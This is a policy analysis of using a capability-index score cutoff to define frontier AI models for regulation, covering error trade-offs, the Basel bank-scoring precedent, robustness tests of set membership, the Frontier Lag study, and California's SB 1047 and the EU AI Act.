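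Evaluators' limited capacity is a good reason to choose which models to examine first, but a bad reason to limit which developers have legal duties, because many duties, such as reporting incidents or protecting a model against theft, take up little of an evaluator's time. A legislator could apply those duties to a wide set of developers and let the regulator pick a smaller number of models for close study. Evaluators already choose which systems to study based on expected risk and how much they would learn.

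### Whether the score tracks danger

For a law about catastrophic harm, the most relevant justification would be that models above the cutoff are much more likely to be dangerous than models below it. There is good reason to expect some relationship between index scores and danger, because planning an attack, finding a flaw in software and troubleshooting a laboratory procedure all draw on the general reasoning and knowledge that the benchmarks in an index measure.

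Even if models with higher index scores are more hazardous on average, there can be many exceptions. Suppose the index score and a hazardous ability have a correlation of 0.8 across models, which would be strong, and both follow a bell curve. A regulator sets the cutoff at the score where a model has an even chance of reaching the danger threshold. A model one standard deviation below the cutoff would still have about a 9 percent chance of reaching that threshold. If there were 30 such models, the cutoff would probably miss two or three dangerous ones.

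Specialised models are a harder case because the correlation may not apply to them. A model trained mainly on biological data could be very good at designing proteins but very bad at programming, and its index score would reflect both. Epoch AI and Brundage and colleagues both concede that general benchmarks can miss such models, and no cutoff can fix this. If the regulator lowered the cutoff enough to include a biology model with a score of 110, it would also cover almost every general-purpose model released in the past two years, and a biology model with a score of 100 would still fall below it.

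*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion to the Joint Research Centre study that Vanschoren co-wrote, likewise argues that a general-purpose model can be behind the frontier on general benchmarks and still give useful help with a cyberattack. A general reasoning benchmark might never reveal that a model can help someone make a dangerous biological agent. The paper proposes two triggers, a capability threshold and a set of safety benchmarks that test for specific harms.

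Safety benchmarks are much less mature than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, many of which cover one narrow problem or contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. To limit the cost, he would require the expensive tests only for models that pass the capability threshold or are intended for high-risk fields. This rule would cover models openly intended for biology, but it could miss a small general-purpose model that was trained on a lot of biology data without being intended for that field.

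#### What would establish the link

The index alone doesn't show how its scores relate to danger. Establishing that relationship would take separate data, which would be hard to interpret because of how evaluators now choose which models to test. If they test only the leading models for hazardous abilities, they learn nothing about the models below the cutoff, which are assumed to be unimportant.

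A useful study would include models with a wide range of index scores, many of them well below any likely cutoff. Evaluators would test each model directly in several fields, such as cyberattack and biological weapons. They would switch off safeguards and provide good tools, so that refusals or poor tools did not hide what the model could do. For each field, they could then estimate how the share of models that reach the danger threshold rises with the index score. The estimate would have to predict the results of models that were not used to produce it. Specialised models would need a separate sample.

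The tests would also need to be checked against the real world, because otherwise the study would only show that one set of benchmarks predicts another. One way to do this is to give beginners a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, let half of them use the model, and see whether that half does better.

Even a well-run study might give an imprecise answer, because dangerous models are rare. If five models out of 80 had reached a danger threshold in biology, the curve's position would depend on those five and could easily be off by several points. Until such a study exists, a legislator can defend an index cutoff as a way to decide which models to examine, but not as a measure of how dangerous they are.

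### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

A cutoff can be rational even when regulators aren't sure which models are dangerous. A regulator can err by including a model that turns out to be harmless or by leaving out one that turns out to be dangerous. If the second mistake is much worse than the first, it makes sense to include models that are probably harmless.

Let p be the probability that a model is risky, a the cost of including a harmless model and b the cost of missing a risky one. Including the model is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × a. Leaving it out has an expected cost of p × b. Including it is therefore the better choice when

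(1 − p) × a < p × b

which rearranges to

p > a / (a + b)

If missing a risky model is 20 times as bad as needlessly including a harmless one, the probability threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. The regulator should include any model more likely than that to be risky, even though up to 95 percent of the models just above the threshold would turn out to be harmless.

| Cost of a miss compared with a needless inclusion | Include a model if its probability of being risky exceeds |
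|---|---|
| equal | 50% |
| 5 times | 16.7% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

Under this rule, the hypothetical model one standard deviation below the cutoff, which has a 9 percent chance of being dangerous, belongs in the set if the ratio is 20 but not if it is 5.

The formula assumes that inclusion prevents the harm completely, but an audit may miss the problem, or the developer may fail to fix it. If inclusion prevents only a fraction e of the harm, the condition becomes p > a / (a + e × b). If e is 0.25 and the ratio is still 20 to 1, the minimum p rises from 4.8 to 16.7 percent. A less effective duty therefore justifies covering fewer models than a more effective one with the same cost.

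#### From a probability to a score

To turn the probability into an index score, the regulator needs the curve that relates the two. Suppose it is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch uses for benchmarks, with half of all models being risky at a score of H and a slope of k. The cutoff is then

cutoff = H − ln(b / a) / k

As an example with invented values, let H be 165 and k be 0.2. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, and dividing it by k puts the cutoff 15 points below H, at 150. A steeper curve, with k at 0.4, raises the cutoff to 157.5. On 3 September 2026, the first cutoff would have admitted 43 models and the second no more than 12. If a miss is 100 times as harmful instead of 20 times, the first cutoff falls to 142.

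None of the inputs is known. H and k would have to come from the kind of study described above. The expected harm from a miss depends on how much damage a dangerous model would do and how likely anyone is to use it that way, and estimates differ enormously. The cost of a needless inclusion is easier to estimate, because companies know what they pay for audits, but it should also include the products that a small company never launches because of the expense.

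Brundage and colleagues accept that people differ in how many needless audits they would tolerate to avoid a miss. They suggest this disagreement would matter less if a regulator with enough technical knowledge could quickly exempt harmless models caught by the rule. In the formula, quick exemptions lower a. Halving it would bring the line down from 4.8 to 2.4 percent, making a wide initial set easier to defend.

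The calculation can expose inconsistent arguments, though it can't produce an exact cutoff. Someone who wants the law to cover few models has to believe that risky models are rare among those left out, that missing one would not do much harm, or that the duties achieve little. By the same reasoning, one law might need more than one cutoff. Notifying the regulator takes almost no effort, so that duty can apply to many models as long as the notices do some good, while a full audit is worthwhile only when a model is more likely to be risky.

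### How bank regulators defended theirs

International bank regulation has used a cutoff on a composite score for more than a decade. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of regulators from the main financial centres, needed a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage, because it wanted them to hold extra capital.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2013) sets out rules for scoring banks in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, connections with other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, and complexity. A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the total for all banks in the sample, multiplied by 10,000, so a bank with 3 percent of the total gets 300 points.

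In its July 2011 consultation document, *Global systemically important banks*, the Basel Committee reported trial scores for 73 banks and tentatively set the first cutoff between the 27th and 28th, where the clustering of scores left a gap. One more bank joined the list on its national supervisor's judgment, bringing the total to 28. The committee later fixed the cutoff at 130 points, using data from the end of 2012. That figure still applied in its latest published assessment, according to its reference page for the scheme, *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*.

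Many banks objected to the Basel Committee's scoring method. The committee replied in *Global systemically important banks* (2011), a cover note to the first rules, that its indicators were approximate and the method was at an early stage, but that the resulting ranking was robust and agreed with experience and sound judgement. Some banks wanted the score to reflect how risky their business was. The committee refused because the score was meant to measure the damage a bank's failure would cause, not its likelihood. After complaints that the method was opaque, it agreed to publish the cutoff and the totals so that outsiders could repeat the calculation.

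The committee also did a lot of economic analysis, but mostly to decide how much extra capital the banks should hold. One method holds that the expected damage from a listed bank should be no greater than from an unlisted one. If a listed bank's failure would be three times as harmful, it should be at most a third as likely to fail. The committee suggests that the bank just below the cutoff could serve as the reference for this comparison. This assumes that society can tolerate that bank's failure, which a cluster in the scores cannot establish. The committee chose the cutoff as a policy judgement and used a gap in the scores to make it look less arbitrary.

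That judgement is easier to accept partly because crossing the scheme's line has limited consequences. A bank with 130 to 229 points needs extra capital worth 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and the requirement rises in steps for each further 100 points. A bank wrongly placed just above the line therefore faces a much lower extra capital requirement than the largest banks do. An AI law that imposed all its duties at a single score would depend far more on that score being right.

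Second, the scores are shares of a total. Banks cannot all gain share at once, so industry growth does not push more and more of them over a fixed cutoff, as general progress does with AI models and a fixed line on the ECI. In a sample of 75 banks, the average score would be about 133 points, close to the cutoff, however much the industry grew. A distance rule for AI models has a similar advantage, but also the same drawback that one company's status depends on what others do. The committee at first planned to hold the totals constant for three years to give banks a stable target. It dropped the plan because exchange rates distorted the scores and each update could have caused a sudden jump.

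The committee gave its categories equal weight, but after three years of data it found that the category for how hard a bank is to replace influenced the results more than intended, so it capped the points a bank could get there. Designers of a capability index could easily run into the same problem when several of their benchmarks test similar skills.

The precedent does not carry over in how firms can respond to the cutoff. The committee wants banks to respond by becoming smaller and simpler, which makes the financial system safer. But a developer can lower its model's index score by hiding what the model can do, which benefits nobody.

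The provision for judgement is more useful. It lets supervisors add a bank that scores below the cutoff, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. A supervisor who wants a lighter requirement for a domestic bank needs a stronger case than one who wants a heavier requirement, which makes it harder to protect a national champion. An AI regulator could use the same power to add a specialised model that scored low on the index but alarmingly high on a test of hazardous ability. The arrangement works for banks partly because exceptions are rare. The first list had only one. If dangerous specialised models became common, a regulator would do better to set a separate danger threshold for each field than to judge models one at a time.

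## Testing how far the set depends on the choices behind it

Even a well-justified cutoff produces a list that depends partly on incidental choices, such as which benchmarks testers ran or which month someone downloaded the scores. Anyone who publishes a frontier set or is affected by one can test how much these choices matter by varying them and seeing which models enter or leave. If a model's status changes whenever someone makes a different but equally reasonable choice, its developer has good grounds to object. A set that passes this test may still be wrong for its purpose.

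### The procedure

Begin by writing down the rule, the index, the edition of the data, the date and the resulting set. Also write down any conclusion that the set supports, such as "no Chinese model is within 5 points of the leader". Then:

1. Move the cutoff up and down in half-point steps, across the range that a reasonable person might have chosen.
2. Resample the scores. Draw a new score for every model from its range of plausible values, apply the whole rule, and repeat several hundred times.
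3. Leave out one benchmark at a time, recalculate the index and apply the rule again.
4. Switch to another index. Scores do not carry over between scales, so choose the cutoff that admits the same number of models.
5. Use an older or newer edition of the same index, keeping the list of models fixed so that only the scores change.
6. Change the test settings, for example by using each model's results with little reasoning instead of its best results.
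7. For each test, report which models stayed in the set and whether the conclusion still held.

The first test is to move the cutoff one point in each direction, which takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet. On 3 September 2026, a fixed cutoff of 150 admitted 43 models. A cutoff of 149 would have admitted 50, and a cutoff of 151 would have admitted 38. The 5-point distance rule put the cutoff at 162, which admitted three models. A cutoff of 161 would have admitted six, and a cutoff of 163 would have admitted two.

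Changing one choice at a time can miss combinations that matter. A model might stay in the set under either a slightly higher cutoff or a new edition of the data alone, but drop out when both change. Statisticians sometimes run every reasonable combination of choices, which they call a specification curve. Five cutoffs, three editions and two indices would give 30 sets, which a computer can easily produce.

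### Measuring how much two sets agree

A simple way to compare two sets is to divide the number of models they share by the number of models that appear in either:

overlap = shared members / all members

The overlap between two sets is the number of models they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 100 percent if the sets are identical and zero if they have nothing in common. For example, when GPT-6 Astra took the lead, the set under the 5-point distance rule shrank from five models to three, as Astra joined and GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol dropped out. The old and new sets share two of six models, so the overlap is 33 percent.

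The same measure shows how sensitive each rule is to its cutoff. The sets at 149 and 151 overlap by 38/50, or 76 percent. When the distance rule's cutoff moves by the same amount, from 161 to 163, the overlap is 2/6, or 33 percent.

Part of that difference comes from the size of the sets. Replacing one model in a set of three reduces the overlap to 50 percent, while replacing one in a set of 43 reduces it only to 95 percent. A percentage alone therefore makes large sets look more stable than they are for developers with models near the threshold, so it should be accompanied by the names of the models that changed status.

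### Leaving out benchmarks

The third test is quick to run. Ho and colleagues report that fitting their version of the index usually takes a few seconds at most, so leaving out each of their 38 benchmarks in turn would take minutes.

The data contain about seven results per model, and a model needs at least four to receive a score. A model with exactly four results therefore loses its score when the analyst removes one of those benchmarks. The analyst should report that model as unscored, not as below the cutoff. The scale can also shift, and removing WinoGrande, the benchmark that anchors the original scale, leaves it undefined. Rescaling every new fit to the ECI's two reference models avoids the problem.

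This test is still needed even though the index's long-run trend looks stable. Ho and colleagues varied the minimum number of benchmarks per model and found that their results stayed very similar. They estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the study's original scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16).

But a trend can be stable while the membership of a set is not, so a regulator applying a cutoff has to worry about errors in individual scores. Those errors largely cancel out in a slope, which is calculated from many models over several years. If every score rose by 2 points, the slope would not change, but several models would cross a fixed cutoff. Epoch AI's current trend for reasoning models, 14 points a year, comes from 13 record-setting models. Raising GPT-5.5 Pro's score by half a point would change that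 slope by less than 0.1 points a year, but it would move the model from 161.7 to 162.2 and into a set with a cutoff of 162.

### The probability that a model belongs

Resampling replaces a yes-or-no answer with a membership probability, the chance that a model's true score reaches the cutoff. If a model reaches the cutoff in 400 of 500 resampled versions of the index, its membership probability is 80 percent.

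Without the resampled scores, a reader can estimate it from the published interval by assuming that the error follows a bell curve. A 90 percent interval on a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so

s = width of the 90 percent interval / 3.29

z = (cutoff − score) / s

The membership probability is the share of a standard bell curve that lies above z.

Epoch AI gives the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, a score of 144.63 and an interval from 142.62 to 147.29. The interval is 4.67 points wide, so s is 1.42. The score is 0.37 points below an illustrative cutoff of 145, so z is 0.37/1.42, or 0.26, and about 40 percent of the curve lies above the cutoff. The model is excluded on its published score, but the evidence only slightly favours excluding it. Google also released versions in May and June under the same name. They score 143.0 and 145.8, so listing only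 "Gemini 2.5 Pro" would be ambiguous at this cutoff.

Two models just below a cutoff can have quite different probabilities:

| Model | Score | 90% interval | Chance of reaching 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.97 | 148.00 to 152.68 | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.63 | 148.55 to 150.84 | 30% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 149.37 | 147.51 to 151.35 | 29% |
| Qwen3-Max | 143.82 | 140.52 to 157.77 | 12% |

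Qwen 3.6 Plus has a lower score than GPT-5.1 but almost the same chance of reaching 150, because its score is less certain.

A bell curve fits Qwen3-Max's error poorly. The model's interval extends 3 points below its score but 14 points above it, so the 12 percent figure is unreliable. GLM-4.7 has nearly the same score but practically no chance of reaching 150, because its interval is much narrower. For a case like Qwen3-Max, an analyst should count the resampled scores directly.

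In Epoch's table of 1 September 2026, 19 models had intervals that included 150, so they could fall on either side of a fixed cutoff at GPT-5's level. The published scores put seven of them in the set and 12 outside it. The set's other 34 members were not in doubt in this way. They include GPT-5, whose score Epoch fixes at 150.

Membership probability does not measure how likely a model is to be dangerous, and it accounts only for errors that the resampling reproduces. For example, resampling public benchmark results will not reveal whether developers of open-weight models train more aggressively for those benchmarks.

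### When the leader's score is uncertain too

A distance rule sets the cutoff relative to the leader's score, so any error in that score carries over to the cutoff. Treating the 3 September cutoff of 162 as exact would ignore the possibility that GPT-6 Astra's true score is 165 or 169.

In each round of resampling, the analyst has to recalculate the whole index, find the leading model, set the cutoff from its new score and then decide which models belong to the set. Drawing each model's score separately would be wrong because some errors, such as a mistake in the scale, raise or lower all the leading models' scores together. Such errors matter for a fixed cutoff of 150 but much less for the distance between two leading models. Epoch AI already used 500 resampled versions of the index to put uncertainty ranges on its trend lines, and an analyst could use the same versions to estimate the probability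 that each model belongs to the set.

The table below shows how much the set depends on the method. It assumes that Astra's score has an interval as wide as Claude Fable 5's and that Astra is always the leader. The last column also assumes that most of the error is shared, with a correlation of 0.8 between Astra's error and the other model's. The true correlation is unknown.

| Model | Score | Cutoff treated as exactly 162 | Leader uncertain, errors independent | Leader uncertain, errors mostly shared |
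|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 60% | 57% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 44% | 46% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.59 | 41% | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.06 | 29% | 36% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.86 | 2% | 10% | 0.4% |

The choice of method makes little difference for models very close to the threshold, but Terra's chance of being in the set ranges from negligible to one in ten depending on the method. If much of the error is shared between models, drawing their scores independently would make the set look less certain than it is.

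The leader can also change between rounds. If errors were independent and the previous record-holder's interval were also as wide as Fable 5's, the previous record-holder would outscore Astra in nearly a quarter of the rounds, putting the average cutoff about 0.4 points above 162. A proper resampling automatically accounts for changes in the leader.

#### GPT-5.5 Pro on 3 September

GPT-5.5 Pro misses the set on that date by 0.29 points, with a score of 161.71 against a cutoff of 162. But Astra's published score is a whole number, so its unrounded score could be anywhere from 166.5 to 167.5, and the cutoff anywhere from 161.5 to 162.5. If Astra's unrounded score is 166.7 or less, GPT-5.5 Pro is in the set. Rounding GPT-5.5 Pro's score as well gives 162, which would add it to the set along with Claude Opus 5.

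A new edition of the data could also easily bring GPT-5.5 Pro into the set. A rise of 0.3 in its score, or a fall of 0.3 in Astra's, would be enough, and past revisions have moved some scores by a point or more. If both scores moved by the same amount in the same direction, GPT-5.5 Pro would stay out.

Further analysis of the same data is unlikely to settle whether GPT-5.5 Pro belongs in the set. It should be reported as borderline, with a 40 to 45 percent probability of belonging. Claude Fable 5 should also be reported as borderline, even though the rule includes it.

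A conclusion can be firm even when the set's membership is uncertain. The strongest Chinese model on that date, Kimi K3, scored 157.3. Even with independent errors, it had only about a 3 percent chance of being within 5 points of the leader, so the conclusion that no Chinese model was that close holds. The same conclusion for 8 points is weaker, because Kimi K3's chance of being within that range was about 25 percent with independent errors and 8 percent with mostly shared ones. An uncertain list is therefore good enough for a researcher who needs only the 5-point conclusion, but not for an auditor who has to decide whether GPT-5.5 Pro needs an audit.

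### Frontier Lag, a large study that tried several of these tests

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used the ECI to measure how far the models tested in academic research trail the best available AI. Studies of AI in medicine, law, programming, education and science often test an old or cheap model and draw conclusions about AI in general. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found 112,303 possibly relevant records from January 2022 to April 2026. They used a DeepSeek language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and it selected 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on a practical task. They could use the ECI to calculate a distance from the frontier for 12,668 of these papers.

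Their frontier on any date is a single model, the one with the highest ECI score available then. If a paper tested several models, they used the best. The gap is

gap = leader's score when the test was run − score of the best model tested

Gringras and Salahshoor found a test date in only 18 percent of the papers whose full text they could read. For the rest, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the tested model's release date if that was later.

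They registered three main hypotheses before the analysis. One was that the median gap would be above zero, and it was 10.45 points. Another concerned papers that tested a weaker model when the same family already had a stronger one, such as Claude 3 Sonnet instead of Claude 3 Opus. These papers' models were a median of 12.63 points behind the stronger sibling. The third was that papers with negative conclusions about AI would have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The data did not support this. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, and its confidence interval included zero. They also estimated that the gap widens by 4.07 points with each year of publication.

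#### Switching to another index

Gringras and Salahshoor then repeated the calculations on two other scales. One is Chatbot Arena, which gives models Elo ratings, like those in chess, based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The other is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis.

| | ECI | Chatbot Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median gap to the leader | 10.45 points | 94 Elo | 5 points |
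| Widening per year | 4.07 points | 29 Elo | 6.9 points |
| Median distance to a stronger sibling | 12.63 points | 112 Elo | 0 points |
| Papers used for the median gap | 12,668 | 11,836 | 10,192 |

Only the signs, not the sizes, are comparable across columns. On all three scales, the typical paper tested a model behind the leader, and the gap grew. The result about stronger siblings held on Chatbot Arena but disappeared on Artificial Analysis.

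A sibling counted only if it had a higher ECI score, so its distance on that scale was positive by construction, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge. Only the other two scales could have contradicted the claim that researchers overlook a substantially better sibling, and the results on one of them, Artificial Analysis, did not support it. Artificial Analysis may have given many pairs the same score, or the matching of model names between the scales may have produced ties. The paper does not determine which, and until somebody does, the claim depends on the choice of index.

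The median distance in the sibling comparison also depends on one pair of models. Of the 4,014 papers, 2,588 (64 percent) pair the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. Because that is more than half, the distance between those two models must be the median. With Epoch's September 2026 scores, the median would be 13.24 points instead of 12.63, although the models and papers have not changed.

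The study's data put the two releases exactly 90 days apart, the most the rule allowed. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 is a day earlier. Correcting the study's date removes the pair and lowers the median by about a third, to 8.54 points.

#### Changing the dates, the models and the definition of the frontier

The main gap is more dependable in its sign than in its size:

| Change to the analysis | Median gap (ECI points) |
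|---|---|
| Original analysis | 10.45 |
| Assume tests took place on the publication date | 14.84 |
| Assume tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Use only papers that state the test date | 3.52 |
| Update the frontier only at the start of each month | 9.73 |
| Use the scored model furthest behind in each paper | 14.01 |
| Read "ChatGPT" as the best OpenAI model then available in it | 2.21 |

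Updating the frontier once a month makes little difference. It lowers the median slightly and raises the yearly widening from 4.07 to 4.69 points. The assumed test date matters far more, because the frontier moves while a paper waits for publication. The 746 papers that state their test date give a gap of 3.52, only a third of the headline figure. These papers are not a random sample, since medical papers state the date much more often than programming papers, so 3.52 can't simply replace the headline figure. But the difference suggests that the headline figure depends heavily on the 180-day assumption.

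The wide range for "ChatGPT" comes from papers that name the product without saying which model they tested. The original analysis assumes these papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tends to make the gap larger. Gringras and Salahshoor could check their assumption against 189 papers whose full text named the model. It had overstated the gap in 119, was correct in 70 and never understated the gap. Correcting those 189 papers did not change the median. The alternative in the table makes the opposite assumption, that every such paper used the best model ChatGPT offered at any subscription level.

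Two people who coded a sample of papers agreed on the main model only 72 percent of the time. After correction for chance, their agreement fell below the study's own standard, and the protocol called for a halt. The researchers instead continued and had a computer apply the rule of taking the highest-scoring model. Changing the capability index would not correct mistakes about which model a paper tested.

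An earlier version of the study reported a gap of 10.85 points, widening by 5.53 points a year. The later version's estimate of the yearly widening is about a quarter lower. Both versions used the same April 2026 snapshot of the ECI, so the difference came from the analysis, not from revised scores.

Gringras and Salahshoor also planned to repeat everything with a price-limited frontier, which would exclude models that cost too much for an ordinary research group. A model would have counted only if it cost at most ten times as much as a cheap reference model on the same date. They never ran this test, because it required every model's price on every date and they had only prices from April 2026. So the study doesn't show whether researchers were behind the best models they could afford.

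The original plan for the unfinished test used the cheapest frontier-level model as the reference. Prices at that level varied by less than a factor of ten, so the limit would have excluded no models and the test could not have changed the results. The researchers therefore changed the reference to the cheapest model in a lower tier.

#### Moving a cutoff and translating it between scales

Gringras and Salahshoor also used a cutoff of 12 points behind the leading model. They counted papers that tested a model at least that far behind, used weak or poorly documented test settings, and had an abstract that generalised about AI without a human comparison. Among papers that should have included such a comparison, 8.9 percent had all three faults.

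They chose 12 points because that is roughly the average improvement between successive generations of the same model line. The four improvements they averaged ranged from 9.9 to 16.3 points, so another researcher could have chosen a different number. Raising the cutoff from 10.45 to 16.72 lowers the rate from 9.6 to 5.4 percent.

To translate the 12-point cutoff to the other scales, they found that it was at the 53rd percentile of all the gaps in their data. They then used the 53rd percentile on Chatbot Arena, which was 94.7 Elo, and on Artificial Analysis, which was 5 points. The rate was 7.9 percent on Chatbot Arena and 10.8 percent on Artificial Analysis. An auditor could translate a frontier cutoff in the same way, as long as both indices score the same models. Here the choice of index mattered less than the choice of cutoff.

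Several planned tests besides the price-limited one are missing from the study. Gringras and Salahshoor intended to recalculate the gap with the benchmarks weighted differently, for example using only programming and mathematics, but did not report the results. They also did not complete the full grid of combined choices. Their finding that academic papers usually test models behind the frontier is still convincing, because it held under every alternative they tried. The 10-point figure is much less reliable, and anyone who cites it should also state the assumption about dates.

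### Whether one score is enough

The index can pass all these tests and still miss something important, because each test ranks models on a single scale. Gringras and Salahshoor found a correlation of 0.93 between ECI scores and Chatbot Arena ratings for the 53 models that had both. That suggests both scales measure something general, but they can still disagree about models near a cutoff. If the models' ECI scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, predicting them from Arena ratings would typically give an error of about 3.6 points, most of the width of a 5-point band.

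In Ho and colleagues' data, the single score explained an average of 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Some of the remaining variation is noise, but the strengths of Claude models in programming and Gemini models with images suggest that some of it reflects real differences between models. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that developers aim for different abilities.

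An index could instead give each model several scores, one for each of four broad abilities, for example. The analyst could then check whether the frontier set stays the same. In this invented example, all the scores are on one scale:

| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Images | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 166 | 165 | 160 | 165 | 164 |
| B | 168 | 160 | 150 | 162 | 160 |
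| C | 156 | 157 | 170 | 157 | 160 |
| D | 158 | 159 | 158 | 157 | 158 |

A cutoff of 160 on the average admits A, B and C, as does a rule requiring a score of at least 165 in one ability. But a rule requiring at least 155 in every ability admits A, C and D, leaving out B, the best of the four at programming. The two sets share two of the four models, an overlap of 50 percent. B and C have the same average but little else in common, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks would want to tell them apart.

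With four scores, the legislator must also decide how to combine them. Admitting any model that leads in one ability produces a wide set, which suits a search for new capabilities. Requiring a high score in every ability narrows the set to all-round models and lets a developer keep a model out of the set by neglecting one skill. Whoever builds a single index also makes this decision, though less visibly, by choosing the benchmarks.

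Estimating more dimensions also takes more data. Models have about seven results each on average, which is little data for estimating four separate abilities, and four ability scores could fit almost any pattern of results for a model with only four. Adding dimensions nearly always improves the fit to the results used in the calculation, so a better fit doesn't show that the extra dimensions are needed. A fairer test would be to hide some benchmark results, predict them with one score and then with four, and compare the errors. If four scores predict the hidden results better and also change the frontier set, the single score is losing information that matters to the cutoff. The simpler index is good enough for this purpose if the set stays the same, even when four scores predict better.

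A single score can misjudge specialised models, but this probably had little effect on *Frontier Lag*. Of the 12,668 main models in its gap calculation, only 11 were programming specialists and none was specially trained for medicine, law or education. It is less clear whether the ECI ranks general models correctly for medical work, because its benchmarks do not directly measure clinical ability and Gringras and Salahshoor did not report the comparisons by type of task that they had planned. A hospital choosing between two models a few ECI points apart would learn more by testing both on its own cases.

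## Writing an index cutoff into law

No statute appears to define frontier models by a score on a capability index. The nearest attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. For a few months, its text covered models based on their expected benchmark performance as well as their training compute.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have placed safety duties on the developers of "covered models". An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on commonly used benchmarks.

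The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 added a date to the alternative test. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the test was whether a developer had used enough computing power to expect "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with over 10^26 operations "in 2024".

The date fixed the alternative test's standard at the 2024 level of performance. Without it, a developer could have argued that the comparison was with whatever 10^26 operations currently achieve, a standard that rises as training methods improve. The drafters wanted a safeguard against gains in training efficiency, so an efficient model from 2028 would count if it matched the 2024 level, even if it needed far less compute.

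But the reference model probably did not exist. According to the same paper, developers had trained the most capable models of the time with 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, and the first model Epoch estimated to have used more than 10^26 came out in February 2025. Developers would then have had to compare their models with benchmark results that nobody had. The bill also left open which benchmarks counted as common and how to combine them.

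An index score would have settled both points, but it would also have shown how quickly the cutoff would become outdated. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model of 2024, has an ECI of 142.7. The weakest 2026 model in Epoch's data scores 142, so a cutoff near o1's score would now cover almost every new model that Epoch scores.

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports critics' concern that the phrase "similar or greater performance" would in time cover smaller models well behind the best ones. The bill's sponsor, Senator Wiener, responded by replacing the performance test with a cost test. Under the bill as amended by July 2024, training a covered model had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing (Orrick, 2024).

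The final text also covered versions of covered models that a developer had fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

### Joining two tests with "and" or "or"

The performance test widened the set of covered models because a model needed to meet only one of the two conditions, while the cost test narrowed it by requiring both. *Legal Considerations* argues that the cost test made no difference at first, since any run above 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations cost less, about $70 million. At that price, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so models trained with between 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations would have been exempt from the start.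 If the price of computation then halved, the exemption would have reached up to about 2.9 × 10^26.

A legislator who combines compute with an index faces the same choice. The table uses four invented models, a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and an index cutoff of 155.

| Model | Training compute | Index score | Compute or index | Compute and index | Compute presumption, with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
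| A | 3 × 10^26 | 165 | covered | covered | covered |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | 146 | covered | exempt | covered unless the developer proves it is weak |
| C | 4 × 10^25 | 163 | covered | exempt | exempt unless the regulator designates it |
| D | 2 × 10^25 | 148 | exempt | exempt | exempt |

The main weakness of compute thresholds is that they miss efficient or distilled models like Model C. Adding an index with "and" doesn't fix this, because a model must then pass both tests. It only removes models like Model B, which took a lot of computation but have fallen behind. That may be enough for a legislator who mainly worries that outdated models will dilute the frontier category.

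President Biden's 2023 executive order combined criteria with both "and" and "or". Its general definition required a model to have tens of billions of parameters and to perform well at dangerous tasks, so it excluded a model with 8 billion parameters, however capable. Its provisional technical test covered general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. A legislator could add a similar separate trigger to an index cutoff to catch specialised biological models.

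The last column of the table describes a third arrangement, in which the developer has to show that a high-compute model is weak and the regulator has to find the strong low-compute models. If every developer of a model like B proves its case and the regulator finds every model like C, this arrangement covers the same models as the index alone would.

### The European route

The EU's AI Act uses this third arrangement, without an index. Its extra duties depend on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble describes these as at least equal to the capabilities of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

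This definition is relative, but it does not state how far behind the leader a model can be. Read strictly, it might cover only the leader and any model that equals it. The plural "models" suggests a group, but the text does not give its size. On the ECI scores of 3 September 2026, a group within 5 points of the leader would have had three members, and a group within 10 points twelve.

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model falls into the category if suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An annex lists seven criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The developer of a designated model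 can ask the Commission to reassess it.

To make the first route practical, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Maldonado notes that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is inferior to the most advanced ones. An index score would be natural evidence. Inkling-Small was 17 points behind the leader on 3 September, so its developer would have had a strong case if the model's training compute had exceeded the threshold.

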